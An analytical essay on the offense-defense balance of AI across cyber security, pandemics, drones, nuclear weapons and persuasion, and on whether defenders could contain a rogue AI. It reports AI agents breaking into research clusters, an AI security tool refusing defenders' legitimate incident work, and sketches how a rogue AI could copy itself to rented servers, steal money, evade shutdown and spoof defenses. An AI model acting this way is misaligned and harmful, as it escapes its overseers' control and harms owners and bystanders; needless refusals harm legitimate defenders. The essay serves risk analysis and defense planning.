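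How long the dangerous period lasts depends partly on systems that never get updates. Some manufacturers stop issuing fixes for devices that people still use, and some owners forget that a device is connected to the internet. A bank can stay fairly safe by keeping its own computers up to date, but a rogue AI looking for somewhere to hide could try any neglected machine in the world. If there were a billion connected devices and only one in a thousand were vulnerable, it would still have a million to choose from.

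A rogue AI could use an old router to help steal passwords or disguise where its messages come from, but the router can't run a frontier model. To run many copies of itself, the AI would need modern chips, which are mostly in professionally managed data centers. Those can be broken into as well, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters. But OpenAI controlled the computers running the tests, so it could begin stopping the runs on July 19, the day of the alert.

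## Does AI help attackers or defenders more in biology, war and persuasion?

OpenAI could stop its runaway agents by ending the test runs, but nobody can switch off a biological virus that is already spreading. Defenders may be gaining on attackers in computer security while losing ground in other fields. In each field, the balance depends on what limits attackers and defenders, which of those limits AI loosens, and how long a response takes.

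### Why vaccines come too late

An attacker who releases a contagious pathogen has to do the work only once, because infected people then spread it. Defenders have to make each dose of vaccine, deliver it, and find someone willing to take it, so their work grows with the number of people they protect.

If infections double every three days and nothing slows the spread, a thousand cases become about a million in 30 days and about a billion in 60. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) compares this kind of growth with the G7 governments' hope of having a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus. The omicron variant of Covid had infected a quarter of the United States and as much as half of Europe 100 days after scientists first sequenced it.

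AI can speed up vaccine design, but researchers can already design a vaccine within a day of sequencing a virus. If testing, manufacturing and distribution take another 99 days, instant design would shorten the whole process by only 1 percent. AI may also shorten some of those other steps, though people will still have to give billions of injections. For some diseases there may be no vaccine to give, as is still the case for HIV after more than forty years of research.

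Amodei concludes that much of the harm from a biological attack would come before any response, and would therefore rely mainly on prevention.

### How much does AI help an attacker?

Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates had the skills to assemble a virus. Hardly any of them would want to start a pandemic. Amodei argues that people with such skills usually have promising careers and a lot to lose. He argues that people who want to kill at random usually lack these skills, but that AI could supply them.

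AI clearly helps novices solve biology problems on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems to solve either with AI models or with only the internet. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate. On three of the four problem sets that both groups tried, they also beat experts who worked without AI. The models often did even better alone, so the novices weren't getting all the help they could have.

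Results from a real laboratory were much weaker. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks on tasks that imitate the steps of making a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. A later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

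One explanation is that people can't learn to work with their hands from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the participants' conversations and notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found another explanation, which is that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, 60 people with AI got far enough to request materials, but only 29 of them ended up with a plan that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, which is 20 percent of those who requested materials but 41 percent of those with a workable plan. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might well find a larger effect.

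Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so an attacker's inexperience offers little protection.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is more reassuring, but its evidence is weaker. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using one of two recent models. Reflection, which developed one of the models, concluded that neither gave them material help. The trial was small, included no laboratory work, and did not produce a statistically significant result, so it can't rule out that the models were useful.

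Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic said in September that it had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for work on randomized controlled trials (RCTs) with experts, but cautions that nobody knows whether such trials over- or underestimate AI's real-world effect.

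A rogue AI would already have the knowledge but would need people or robots to do the physical work. The lab trial is a rough test of whether AI can guide inexperienced people through that work. However, the participants had to work out what to ask, while a rogue AI could give its helper complete instructions. It might eventually need no helper. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much of a simulated laboratory workflow OpenAI's latest model could carry out by itself, using harmless organisms.

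### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things come in a left-handed or a right-handed form, like gloves, and all known life uses the same form of each. In 2024, a group of prominent scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, in which every such molecule would be reversed. The enzymes that break down biological material are shaped to fit natural molecules and might not fit the reversed ones. Immune systems might fail to stop mirror bacteria for a similar reason. Amodei writes that in the worst case the bacteria could crowd out all other life on Earth.

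Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, and doing so would be very difficult. According to a report accompanying the scientists' warning, it could plausibly be done within one to a few decades. Amodei fears that an AI system far more capable than today's could find a way much sooner. It is also uncertain how dangerous the bacteria would be, and making some to find out would be unsafe.

If mirror bacteria were released, defenders would have few good options, because vaccines work by preparing the immune system, which the bacteria might evade. The best defense is for nobody to make them. People have a strong reason to agree to that, because the bacteria would threaten whoever created them. A rogue AI could not be infected, but it would still have a lot to lose while it depended on people for its hardware.

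### Defenses that work on any pathogen

Esvelt wants countries to install defenses in advance that work even against unknown pathogens. Suppose each infected person infects three others. One case then leads to about 59,000 new cases in the tenth round of infection (3¹⁰). If cleaner air blocks half of all transmission, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round has only about 58 cases. If it blocks 70 percent, each person infects 0.9 others on average and the outbreak dies out. To stop a disease as contagious as measles, where each person would otherwise infect 15 others, defenses have to block more than 93 percent of transmission.

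Esvelt estimates that a tenth of Americans would have to keep going to work in a pandemic to supply essentials such as food, water and power, keep order and care for the sick. He would equip them from a stockpile of powered respirators, which blow filtered air into a mask. These would have to be better than existing models and comfortable enough to wear all day. By his rough calculation, someone sharing a small room with a measles patient might be exposed to 10,000 infectious units, and a good respirator in perfect condition would still let through between one and six.

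Ventilation and ultraviolet light protect people without their having to do anything. Airliners replace their cabin air more than 20 times an hour, but doing the same in ordinary buildings would be expensive and often noisy. Esvelt is more hopeful about far-UVC, ultraviolet light with a wavelength so short that it can't get through the outermost layer of skin or eyes. He expects overhead lamps to remove more than 90 percent of germs from air and surfaces within seconds. But researchers have done few studies of its long-term safety, and high doses can produce ozone.

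If the lamps turn out to be safe, employers may want them to prevent colds and flu, even if they never think about bioterrorism. Esvelt cites an estimate that common infectious diseases cost the American economy about $300 billion in 2017, or $2,000 per worker. Unlike most defenses against rare disasters, the lamps could pay for themselves in an ordinary year.

Sewage monitoring would give earlier warning. Laboratories would sequence all the genetic material in airport wastewater and look for anything growing exponentially. Esvelt estimated that covering all American ports of entry would cost under $1 billion a year. If infections double every three days, an alarm at 1,000 cases instead of a million gives defenders 30 extra days. Monitoring would be even more valuable against a slow disease like HIV, which can spread for years before its victims feel ill.

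Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders and refuse dangerous ones. Esvelt thinks secure, universal screening could cut unauthorized access more than a hundredfold. But American law did not require screening when Amodei wrote about it in January 2026. In an MIT study, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Unlike clean air, screening depends on recognizing what is dangerous, so it could miss a pathogen with a new design.

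### Do physical obstacles favor the defenders?

Barak is less sure about biology than about computer security. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he points out that an attacker needs materials, manufacturing and a means of distribution as well as information, and must arrange them all without getting caught. Biological, chemical and nuclear attacks are very rare, unlike cyberattacks. But he suspects that information is a bigger obstacle for biological weapons than for chemical or nuclear ones, because many people could get the equipment. He expects open models to improve until developers can no longer prevent people from getting dangerous advice, and he would use the time until then to build other defenses.

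Buterin is more optimistic. In the AI 2027 scenario, a rogue AI silently infects almost everyone with a dozen engineered pathogens in 2030 and then triggers them. *My response to AI 2027* argues that filtered air, ultraviolet light and devices that constantly test for infection would make such a clean victory much less realistic. A commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* objects that governments rarely build such defenses beforehand, and that even Covid did not lead to massive investment in them.

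The commenter's argument is stronger for now, since no country has put far-UVC lamps in most of its buildings. Hendrycks and colleagues consider biology offense-dominant because cures take so much longer to develop than new threats. Attacks have been rare, which is good evidence that physical obstacles have mattered. But past attackers had no help from expert AI, and most of them did not want to start a pandemic that could kill their own side. Clean air could shift the balance a great deal because it removes the defenders' greatest weakness, their late start.

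### Drones and nuclear weapons

An attacker with drones needs factories, operators and a way past jamming, while the defender's main concern is the cost of shooting the drones down. An Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone costs tens of thousands of dollars, and one interceptor for the American Patriot system costs about $4 million. If a drone costs $40,000 and the defender fires one Patriot interceptor at each, defense costs 100 times as much as attack. But Ukraine has also brought down such drones with small interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars. If each of these costs $4,000 and every one hits, defense costs a tenth as much as attack.

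AI helps both attackers and defenders in drone warfare. A drone that can recognize its target doesn't need a radio link that defenders can jam, and one operator can control many drones at once. Interceptors gain the same abilities. Amodei worries that a swarm of millions or billions of armed drones, directed by powerful AI, could defeat any army. There is no evidence yet of how such a swarm would perform. A rogue AI would also have to build or seize factories to make one, and people would be much more likely to notice that than a copy of the AI hidden on a server.

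AI also shortens the time between spotting a target and attacking it, so governments may let AI systems respond without waiting for a person. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia. If leaders expected an AI-run attack to disable their forces within minutes, they would have less time for that kind of judgment. Faster decisions could therefore start a war by mistake even if they gave neither side an advantage.

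Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it. States hide them on submarines and mobile launchers, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might find both. Suppose a state has ten submarines at sea and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each one. If these chances are independent, the attacker finds all ten only 60 percent of the time, and a single American missile submarine can carry around 90 warheads. They may not be independent, though, because a sensor that reveals one submarine will probably reveal others of the same design. The owner could respond with quieter submarines or decoys, but only if it knew about the sensor.

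Missile defense is the other way to escape retaliation. The United States spent heavily on it during the Cold War under the Strategic Defense Initiative but never built a shield that would stop every missile. Nuclear attack is still far cheaper than defense against it, which helps several great powers survive because none can safely conquer another. The threat of retaliation gives much less protection against a rogue AI with no territory to threaten.

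### Persuasion

Someone who runs an influence campaign has to write a lot of material, gain people's trust and get their attention. AI removes almost all the work of writing. Defenders have to find the campaign and answer it, and AI makes both easier too.

In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with AI models. Training a model to persuade made it as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and better instructions made it as much as 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual had a smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

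The same skill can correct false beliefs. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, a conversation with an AI model reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. But participants in both studies had agreed to talk to the model, while a real campaign first has to get people to listen.

An AI company can look for influence campaigns among its own users if it keeps records of what they ask its models to write. It has no such records for operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers, and nobody can count the campaigns that go unnoticed.

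Amodei is more concerned about AI companions that get to know people over several years and gradually change their opinions. Experiments with short conversations can't show how strong that effect would be. A rogue AI might also need to persuade only a few officials or engineers, and we can learn little about its chances from average effects on the public.

### The fields compared

*You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* argues that people who call biology offense-dominant often misunderstand the idea. In the table, a lean toward attack means only that the field is currently offense-dominant, not that an attack is likely or would succeed.

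| Field | Present lean | Time to respond | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer security | Attack where owners don't install fixes; probably defense in the long run | Hours to months | Moderate: many real cases, but few reliable totals |
| Pandemic pathogens | Attack | Months for a vaccine; no delay for clean air that is already in place | Good on the speed of spread, weak on how much AI helps |
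| Mirror bacteria | Attack, if anyone can make them | Unknown | Weak: theory only |
| Drones | Unclear and changing quickly | Minutes in battle; months for new countermeasures | Moderate on costs, weak on large AI-controlled swarms |
| Nuclear weapons | Attack, which helps to deter conquest | Minutes | Good on missile defense, weak on whether AI can find submarines |
| Persuasion | Roughly even | Hours to months | Moderate from experiments, weak on real campaigns |

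## Are defending AI systems held back by rules that a rogue ignores?

Defenders with better technology can still lose if they have to wait for permission to use it. A rogue AI can break the law, lie to anyone and ignore harm to bystanders. This freedom would hardly matter under the assumption Paul Christiano describes in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). For any strategy a misaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, the assumption holds that a group of people with similar resources and the help of aligned AI systems has an analogous strategy that gains about as much. The influence has to be flexible, so that the people can decide later what to do with it.

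The name comes from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same strategy. Both would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have a winning strategy.

Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI and each copying whatever works for the AI. All 100 players are then in the same position, so people should end up with 99 percent of the influence on average. Christiano took this argument from another researcher, Jessica Taylor.

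People can copy a rogue AI's strategy quite badly and still lose little. If people start with 99 percent of resources and rules halve what each human group achieves with its share, people still get 49.5 ÷ 50.5, or 98 percent, of the total. Rules that slow growth do far more harm. If the AI doubles its resources every year and people double theirs every two years, the AI catches up in a little over 13 years.

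### Moves that people can't copy

Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for an argument, and he listed many ways it could fail. One is that people's goals are hard to specify. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips can count them, but it is much harder to train an AI to "gain influence and leave me free to decide how to use it." People may therefore get systems that earn money this quarter but do little to protect their owners' position later.

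People are also fragile. A rogue AI that no longer needed human workers could release a pandemic with little harm to itself, but people can't respond by releasing one of their own. An AI can frighten people or talk them out of their goals, and they may have no similar way to influence it.

A reckless actor can make threats that nobody else would. Suppose the AI in the example demands 10 percent of the world's resources and threatens a war that would destroy half of everything. People would have 89 percent left if they gave in and 49.5 percent if they fought. They can't credibly make the same threat in return, because they own nearly everything the war would destroy. A policy of never giving in would help only if the AI believed they would follow it and cared about the result.

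Some people may not even try to compete. In the comments, Christiano worried that they might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because doing so seemed wise at the time.

Wei Dai, who has often questioned Christiano's alignment proposals, saw a conflict between obedience and competitiveness. An AI that defers to its user will go along with the user's mistakes, which a misaligned AI can exploit. The deferential AI may also be unable to use a strategy too subtle for the user to understand. Christiano replied that he wasn't thinking of narrow orders such as "start a car company." The user would ask the AI to make money and keep the user in control of it, and the AI would act on what the user would want after reflection. That would give the AI enough freedom to compete, but people would have to trust its judgment about what they would want. Few organizations in 2026 give the AI systems that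 defend them nearly this much freedom.

### What slows defenders down

A bank can't legally break into a server to recover stolen money, and a cloud provider may need a formal request before it hands over a customer's data. Britain's "active cyber defence" program excludes hacking back at attackers, according to *UK Active Cyber Defence* (2019), which groups hacking back with actions that risk escalation or retaliation. A counterattack could also harm bystanders, such as a hospital whose computer a rogue AI is using for its attack.

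The defenders' own AI may refuse to help. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, it first used a commercial tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. 鲍's *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文*, a Chinese account of an article by Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf, reports that the tool's safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender studying an attack from an attacker asking for help. Hugging Face had to switch to a model based on the open-weight GLM-5.2, whose safeguards it could set itself. Bianco's *The safety penalty* (2026) warns that such refusals are hampering security teams during incidents.

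Dave Chismon of the NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, thinks defenders face a more basic problem than refusals. His September 2026 NCSC piece, *One does not simply defend agentically*, begins with the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems are always political.

An attacker gets a clear signal of success because an exploit either works or doesn't, so an attacking AI agent can try a thousand approaches and keep the one that works. A defender often gets no such signal, because a quiet network may mean that the defense worked or that the intruder is hiding.

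Defenders also act on the systems they are trying to protect. Martin gives two of Chismon's examples, a patch that takes down a company's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of its business. In July 2024, with no attacker involved, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each risky action and answer for it. He notes that some company directors would see little difference between an attack that stops their computers and a defensive mistake that does the same, except that they can reprimand the defender.

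Chismon's argument applies better to a criminal who loses little by failing than to a rogue AI that has to stay hidden. Each failed attempt could expose the AI. It also has a problem similar to the defender's, because silence could mean that nobody has noticed it or that investigators are watching.

### Choosing what to automate

The NCSC proposes five criteria for judging the risk of automating a defensive action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table shows how a plain reading of each applies to two possible responses to the runaway freight agent.

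| Criterion | Hold one suspicious payment for an hour | Switch off the freight company's booking system |
|---|---|---|
| Reach: how much does the action touch? | One payment | Every ship and customer |
| Impact: how bad is a mistake? | A supplier waits | Cargo misses its ship |
| Criticality: how essential is the system? | Usually low | High |
| Predictability: do we know what will happen? | Yes | Partly; other systems may depend on it |
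| Reversibility: can we undo it? | Yes, in seconds | Not for ships that have left |

A bank could reasonably let AI do the first by itself, while the second needs a person. In *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, Heaton (2026) summarizes the NCSC's advice on where to start, which is to let the AI advise a person, limit it to certain systems, and choose actions that are easy to undo.

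The NCSC is also planning a much more ambitious system, Cyber Shield, which would pair "red" AI agents that search for weaknesses with "blue" agents that defend against attacks as they happen. They would protect government networks and essential services, within limits set by the owners, the government or regulators. According to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*, the agents would need to share what they learn across organizations and block malicious websites nationwide, among other things. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC has given no timeline.

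Security professionals quoted by Computer Weekly doubt that organizations with old equipment and slow repairs can defend themselves at machine speed. One asks whether anyone will act on what the scanners find. Another says that many break-ins come from weak passwords and badly configured systems, which an AI agent might not flag. Also, if a national system wrongly blocked a website that hospitals needed, all of them would lose access at once.

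### What slows a rogue down

A rogue AI can ignore the law, but it also can't rely on it. It can't sign a lease in its own name, sue a supplier that keeps its deposit, or call the police when someone robs it. But in 2024, METR studied how rogue systems might copy themselves and spread, and found no decisive barrier. It thought they could earn money through email fraud, buy chips through shell companies, and hide most of their computers if they were competent enough.

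*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) breaks the task into four requirements: the agent has to work without human help, get its own money and computing power, move or copy itself so that no single actor can easily shut it down, and adapt as conditions change. Failing at any one would probably stop it eventually. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that models couldn't reliably pass cloud providers' identity checks and lost track of long tasks. Agents have improved a great deal since then. Cryptocurrency can replace a bank account, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) discusses agents that might use it to keep running against everyone's wishes.

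Hardware constrains the most capable systems more. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) points out that a rogue frontier model would have to steal or recreate its own weights and might need specialized equipment to run them. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still described full escape as hypothetical in October, after the summer's break-ins. That may soon change. Vermes, in *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*, quotes a forecast in a METR study from earlier in 2026 that rogue deployments would become substantially more robust within months.

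A rogue AI becomes harder to hide as it takes over more computers. Suppose the owner of each hijacked computer has a 0.5 percent chance of noticing the rogue in a given week, independently of the others. The rogue's chance of getting through the week unnoticed is 61 percent with 100 computers and less than 1 percent with 1,000. One discovery can set the rogue back severely, because the defenders can copy its files, run it on an isolated machine to see how it behaves, and search for the same files elsewhere.

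A rogue also has its own alignment problem. Defenders get better models every few months, so a rogue that never improves will fall behind. But if it retrains itself or builds a successor, the new system may not share its goals. Even exact copies could disagree after weeks of separate experience, and one careless copy could expose the rest.

### A hypothetical weekend

The following incident is invented. It begins at 1 a.m. on a Saturday, when the freight agent escapes.

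| Hour | The rogue | The defenders | What costs time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies itself to 20 rented servers, using the freight company's money | Notice nothing | Nothing yet |
| 1 | Tries to rent 200 more, but fails an identity check | The bank's AI flags the payments but may only send an alert | The rogue has no legal identity; the bank requires human approval |
| 4 | Finds a provider abroad with weaker checks and rents 40 servers | A bank analyst reads the alert and calls the freight company, but nobody answers | It is the middle of the night |
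| 8 | Looks for new sources of money | A manager confirms the theft, and the bank freezes the account | The company keeps the original agent running because it is booking real cargo |
| 10 | The copies stop trusting messages from the original | Staff take over the bookings and stop the original agent | The copies can't tell whether investigators are impersonating it |
| 12 | Continues on 60 servers | The bank asks the first provider to act | The provider's lawyers want a written request |
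| 15 | Loses 20 servers | The first provider pauses them and saves their contents | The provider abroad hasn't answered |
| 56 | Loses its last known servers | Staff abroad return to work on Monday and read the request | Nobody had arranged emergency contacts |

The bank's AI flagged the theft within an hour, but stopping the first 20 servers took another 14 hours. The defenders' best chance came when the identity check delayed the rogue for three hours while it had only those 20 servers, but they spent that time waiting for someone to read an alert. If the bank had let its AI hold further payments, the rogue might not have been able to pay the provider abroad, unless it had already moved enough money elsewhere.

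### Permission in advance

Card companies already use this kind of advance permission. Their software declines a suspicious purchase at once, and the customer can approve it later. A cloud provider could similarly write into its contracts that AI may pause a suspicious server and save its contents. If p is the chance that an alert is real, L is the extra loss from waiting for a person, and C is the cost of acting by mistake, the AI should act immediately when

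p × L > (1 − p) × C.

Suppose waiting for a person would cost $200,000 if an alert were real, and pausing the server by mistake would cost $5,000. If one alert in ten is real, waiting costs an average of $20,000 per alert and pausing costs $4,500, so the AI should pause the server. On a hospital server where a mistaken pause would cost $1 million, pausing would cost an average of $900,000 per alert, so the AI should wait.

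False alarms can easily make the pause a net loss. If a provider has a million customers and its AI wrongly flags one in 10,000 each day, it will raise 100 false alarms a day. If it also flags one real case, only about 1 percent of alerts are real, and the expected benefit of pausing after an alert is $1,980, against an expected cost of $4,950. The pause becomes worthwhile again if the provider can shorten it enough that a mistake costs only $1,000.

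The formula is dangerous when the possible loss, L, is enormous. If L is the end of civilization, even a very weak alert would justify almost any action. Permission given in advance should therefore cover only specific, limited actions and expire unless a person renews it.

Defenders could safely make other preparations before an incident. Banks and cloud providers could agree on what information to share and keep emergency contacts who answer at night. AI companies could verify security teams in advance so that their models don't refuse to help them during an attack. Wolf also proposes building open models for defense and deploying them before the next attack, though attackers could download the models too.

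Attacking other people's computers is much harder to authorize safely, because the defender may have the wrong target and can't easily see what else depends on it. Courts have sometimes allowed a limited form of this. In 2021, an American court let the FBI remove hackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned email servers without asking the owners. The FBI didn't repair the flaws that had let the hackers in or remove other malicious software.

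A rogue AI would try to use these permissions too. It could steal a verified defender's login, or fake signs of an attack so that automatic defenses pause the servers of whoever is hunting it. An agreement also binds only those who sign it. Once rogue copies are spread across many organizations, no one has the authority to shut them all down, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out. In the invented weekend, the provider abroad might never have signed, which would have given the rogue a good reason to choose it.

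## Can one rogue system cause a catastrophe when most systems are good?

A rogue AI that survives on one uncooperative provider's servers is far from able to take over the world, but it could still try to cause catastrophic damage. A stronger majority of good systems can prevent a takeover by defeating the rogue AI, but to prevent catastrophic damage they have to stop every serious attempt in time.

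### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of gray. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People can't un-invent a technology, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black ball through luck, not careful policy.

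Atomic bombs are hard to make because they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the secret. If a government had closed physics departments, some students would have guessed the reason, and if it had confiscated glass and batteries, some people would have hidden theirs. In Bostrom's story, extortionists, nihilists and people who just want to see what happens destroy many cities.

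Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition." That condition has three features. Governments can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual," would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too.

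Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He describes four kinds of vulnerability. The last column of the table shows how a balance of power among AI systems might affect each.

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | Effect of a balance of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy nukes | A few people who want destruction | Helps, but only if the majority catches nearly all of them |
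| 2a | A nuclear first strike that the attacker can safely make | Powerful states with a reason to attack | May make things worse by adding rivals to fear |
| 2b | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight damage | Little, since none of them is a rogue |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Researchers who believe it is safe | Unclear: rivals might find the mistake, or hurry one another |

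Mistakes of the last kind happen. Before an American bomb test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons. The actual yield was 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. Bostrom also imagines the builders of the first atomic bomb learning that it had a 1 percent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and that settling the question would take ten years. They might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. Several AI powers of similar strength could face the same pressure to run a risky experiment, even if all their systems were aligned.

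### One success is enough

A rogue AI that wants destruction, or a person who uses AI to cause it, belongs in the first row of the table. Suppose 1,000 such actors each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of carrying out a catastrophic attack. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds within a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Stronger defenses help only by lowering each actor's chance of causing a catastrophe. If they halve that chance, the yearly risk falls to 39 percent. To reduce the yearly risk to 1 percent, defenders have to cut each actor's chance to about 1 in 100,000.

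However, the actors may not be independent. If they were copies of one model that either all succeeded or all failed, the yearly risk would be only 0.1 percent, but if they succeeded, the world would suffer 1,000 attacks at once. One person's attack could also give others the idea. But defenders who caught one attacker might learn how to stop the rest.

AI could greatly increase the number of people able to cause a catastrophe. Suppose one person in a million would start a deadly pandemic if they could. Among the 30,000 people who Esvelt estimated could assemble a virus, we would expect 0.03 such people, so probably none. If AI gave the same ability to all 8 billion people, we would expect 8,000. The one-in-a-million rate is made up, but the ratio between the two results doesn't depend on it.

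Bengio's objection about the choice of weapon applies here too, and one reply to Barnett adds that a smart attacker will also pick the weakest spot within the weakest field. Suppose defenders stop 99 percent of attacks in nine fields and 80 percent in a tenth. An attacker who picks a field at random succeeds 2.9 percent of the time, but one who knows about the tenth field succeeds 20 percent of the time. Defenders who measured their average success would therefore greatly overestimate their safety. They may also have overlooked a field altogether. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* argues that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any specific plan we can come up with.

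### Many dangerous inventions at once

Barak rejects Bostrom's hypothesis because he expects aligned systems to find each danger first. Aaron Scher, an AI governance researcher, replied in the comments that superintelligent systems might produce about a hundred years of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies. Defenders would need a workable answer to each one in time, and Scher expects them to fail at least once.

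Suppose ten dangerous technologies arrive and defenders contain each with probability 0.95. If the outcomes are independent, they contain all ten with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

If the probability for each is 0.99, the probability for the whole set is about 0.90. For the whole set to reach 0.99, the probability for each must be 0.999.

Barak objected that this reasoning seemed to give attack an infinite advantage over defense. A participant in the discussion of *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* replied that a finite advantage can be enough. Nobody could have stopped an asteroid heading for Earth in 1825, although a more advanced civilization might have. Similarly, defending against some technologies may take more than defenders can manage in a few years.

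*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes the assumption of independence because one invention may make later ones less dangerous. Bostrom allows for this when he writes that a vulnerability closes once people can affordably prevent the damage. If defenders contain the first technology with probability 0.95, and each success halves their chance of failing with the next, they contain all ten with probability 0.90, instead of 0.60 if that chance stayed the same. But if the ten arrive within five years, containing several of them may require the same laboratories and officials at once, so one success could leave fewer resources for the next.

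There may also be fewer black balls than Scher fears. A commenter on *ASI existential risk reconsidering alignment as a goal*, an essay by the physicist Michael Nielsen, doubts that any plausible physical technology outside biotechnology, and maybe nanotechnology, could bring ruin. If only two of the ten technologies could, a 0.95 chance of avoiding ruin from each would give an overall chance of 0.90. The commenter's guess is reasonable for the technologies we know of, but it could miss future ones, just as people in 1900 would not have listed nuclear weapons.

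### AI projects as draws from the urn

Scher also applies the urn to AI itself. Each new project draws a system that may be aligned or misaligned. If each project has a 5 percent chance of misalignment, and the draws are independent, five projects have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one misaligned system.

More projects also give thieves more targets. In Scher's example, a hacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing the model from a single central project. With three projects that have different security, the hacker's chance against each might fall to 33 percent, but the chance of stealing at least one model would rise to 70 percent (1 − 0.67³).

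A balance of power needs several projects, and each added project might produce a misaligned system. But the other projects can also stop a rogue system. Suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of producing a misaligned system, which always causes a catastrophe if it has no rivals. A single project then carries a 5 percent risk of catastrophe. Five projects are safer than one if the others stop each rogue more than about 80 percent of the time, since 5 × 5 percent × 20 percent is 5 percent.

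Scher doubts that the defenders would do so well, and believes that attackers trying to destroy humanity would beat equally strong defenders. People die easily and can't come back, and a rogue might gain control by threatening a small number of them. However, Barak assumes that the defenders have far more resources than the attackers. Scher's argument is most worrying for a balance among a few projects of similar size, where one rogue could hold a fifth of the world's AI resources from the start.

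### How much warning would defenders get?

If the chance of making a discovery first is proportional to research effort, defenders with 50 times the attackers' resources will find a given danger first 98 percent of the time. They will find all of ten such dangers first about 82 percent of the time. This supports Barak's answer to Bostrom, but finding a danger only a day before the attackers do would be useless.

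In Barak's MD5 example, defenders had eight years of warning. At Scher's pace, twenty times faster, they would have less than five months. AI might replace a lot of vulnerable software in that time, but builders could hardly install clean air systems in every building. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin concedes that many of his countermeasures look unrealistic to deploy soon in today's world. He answers that a world facing such an attack would have better technology, but this works only if construction and manufacturing speed up along with research.

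Defenders would also have Szilard's problem. To get millions of people to prepare for a new weapon, they would probably have to describe it, and attackers would hear the description too. They could avoid this with defenses that work against many threats, such as clean air, which they can justify without naming a particular pathogen.

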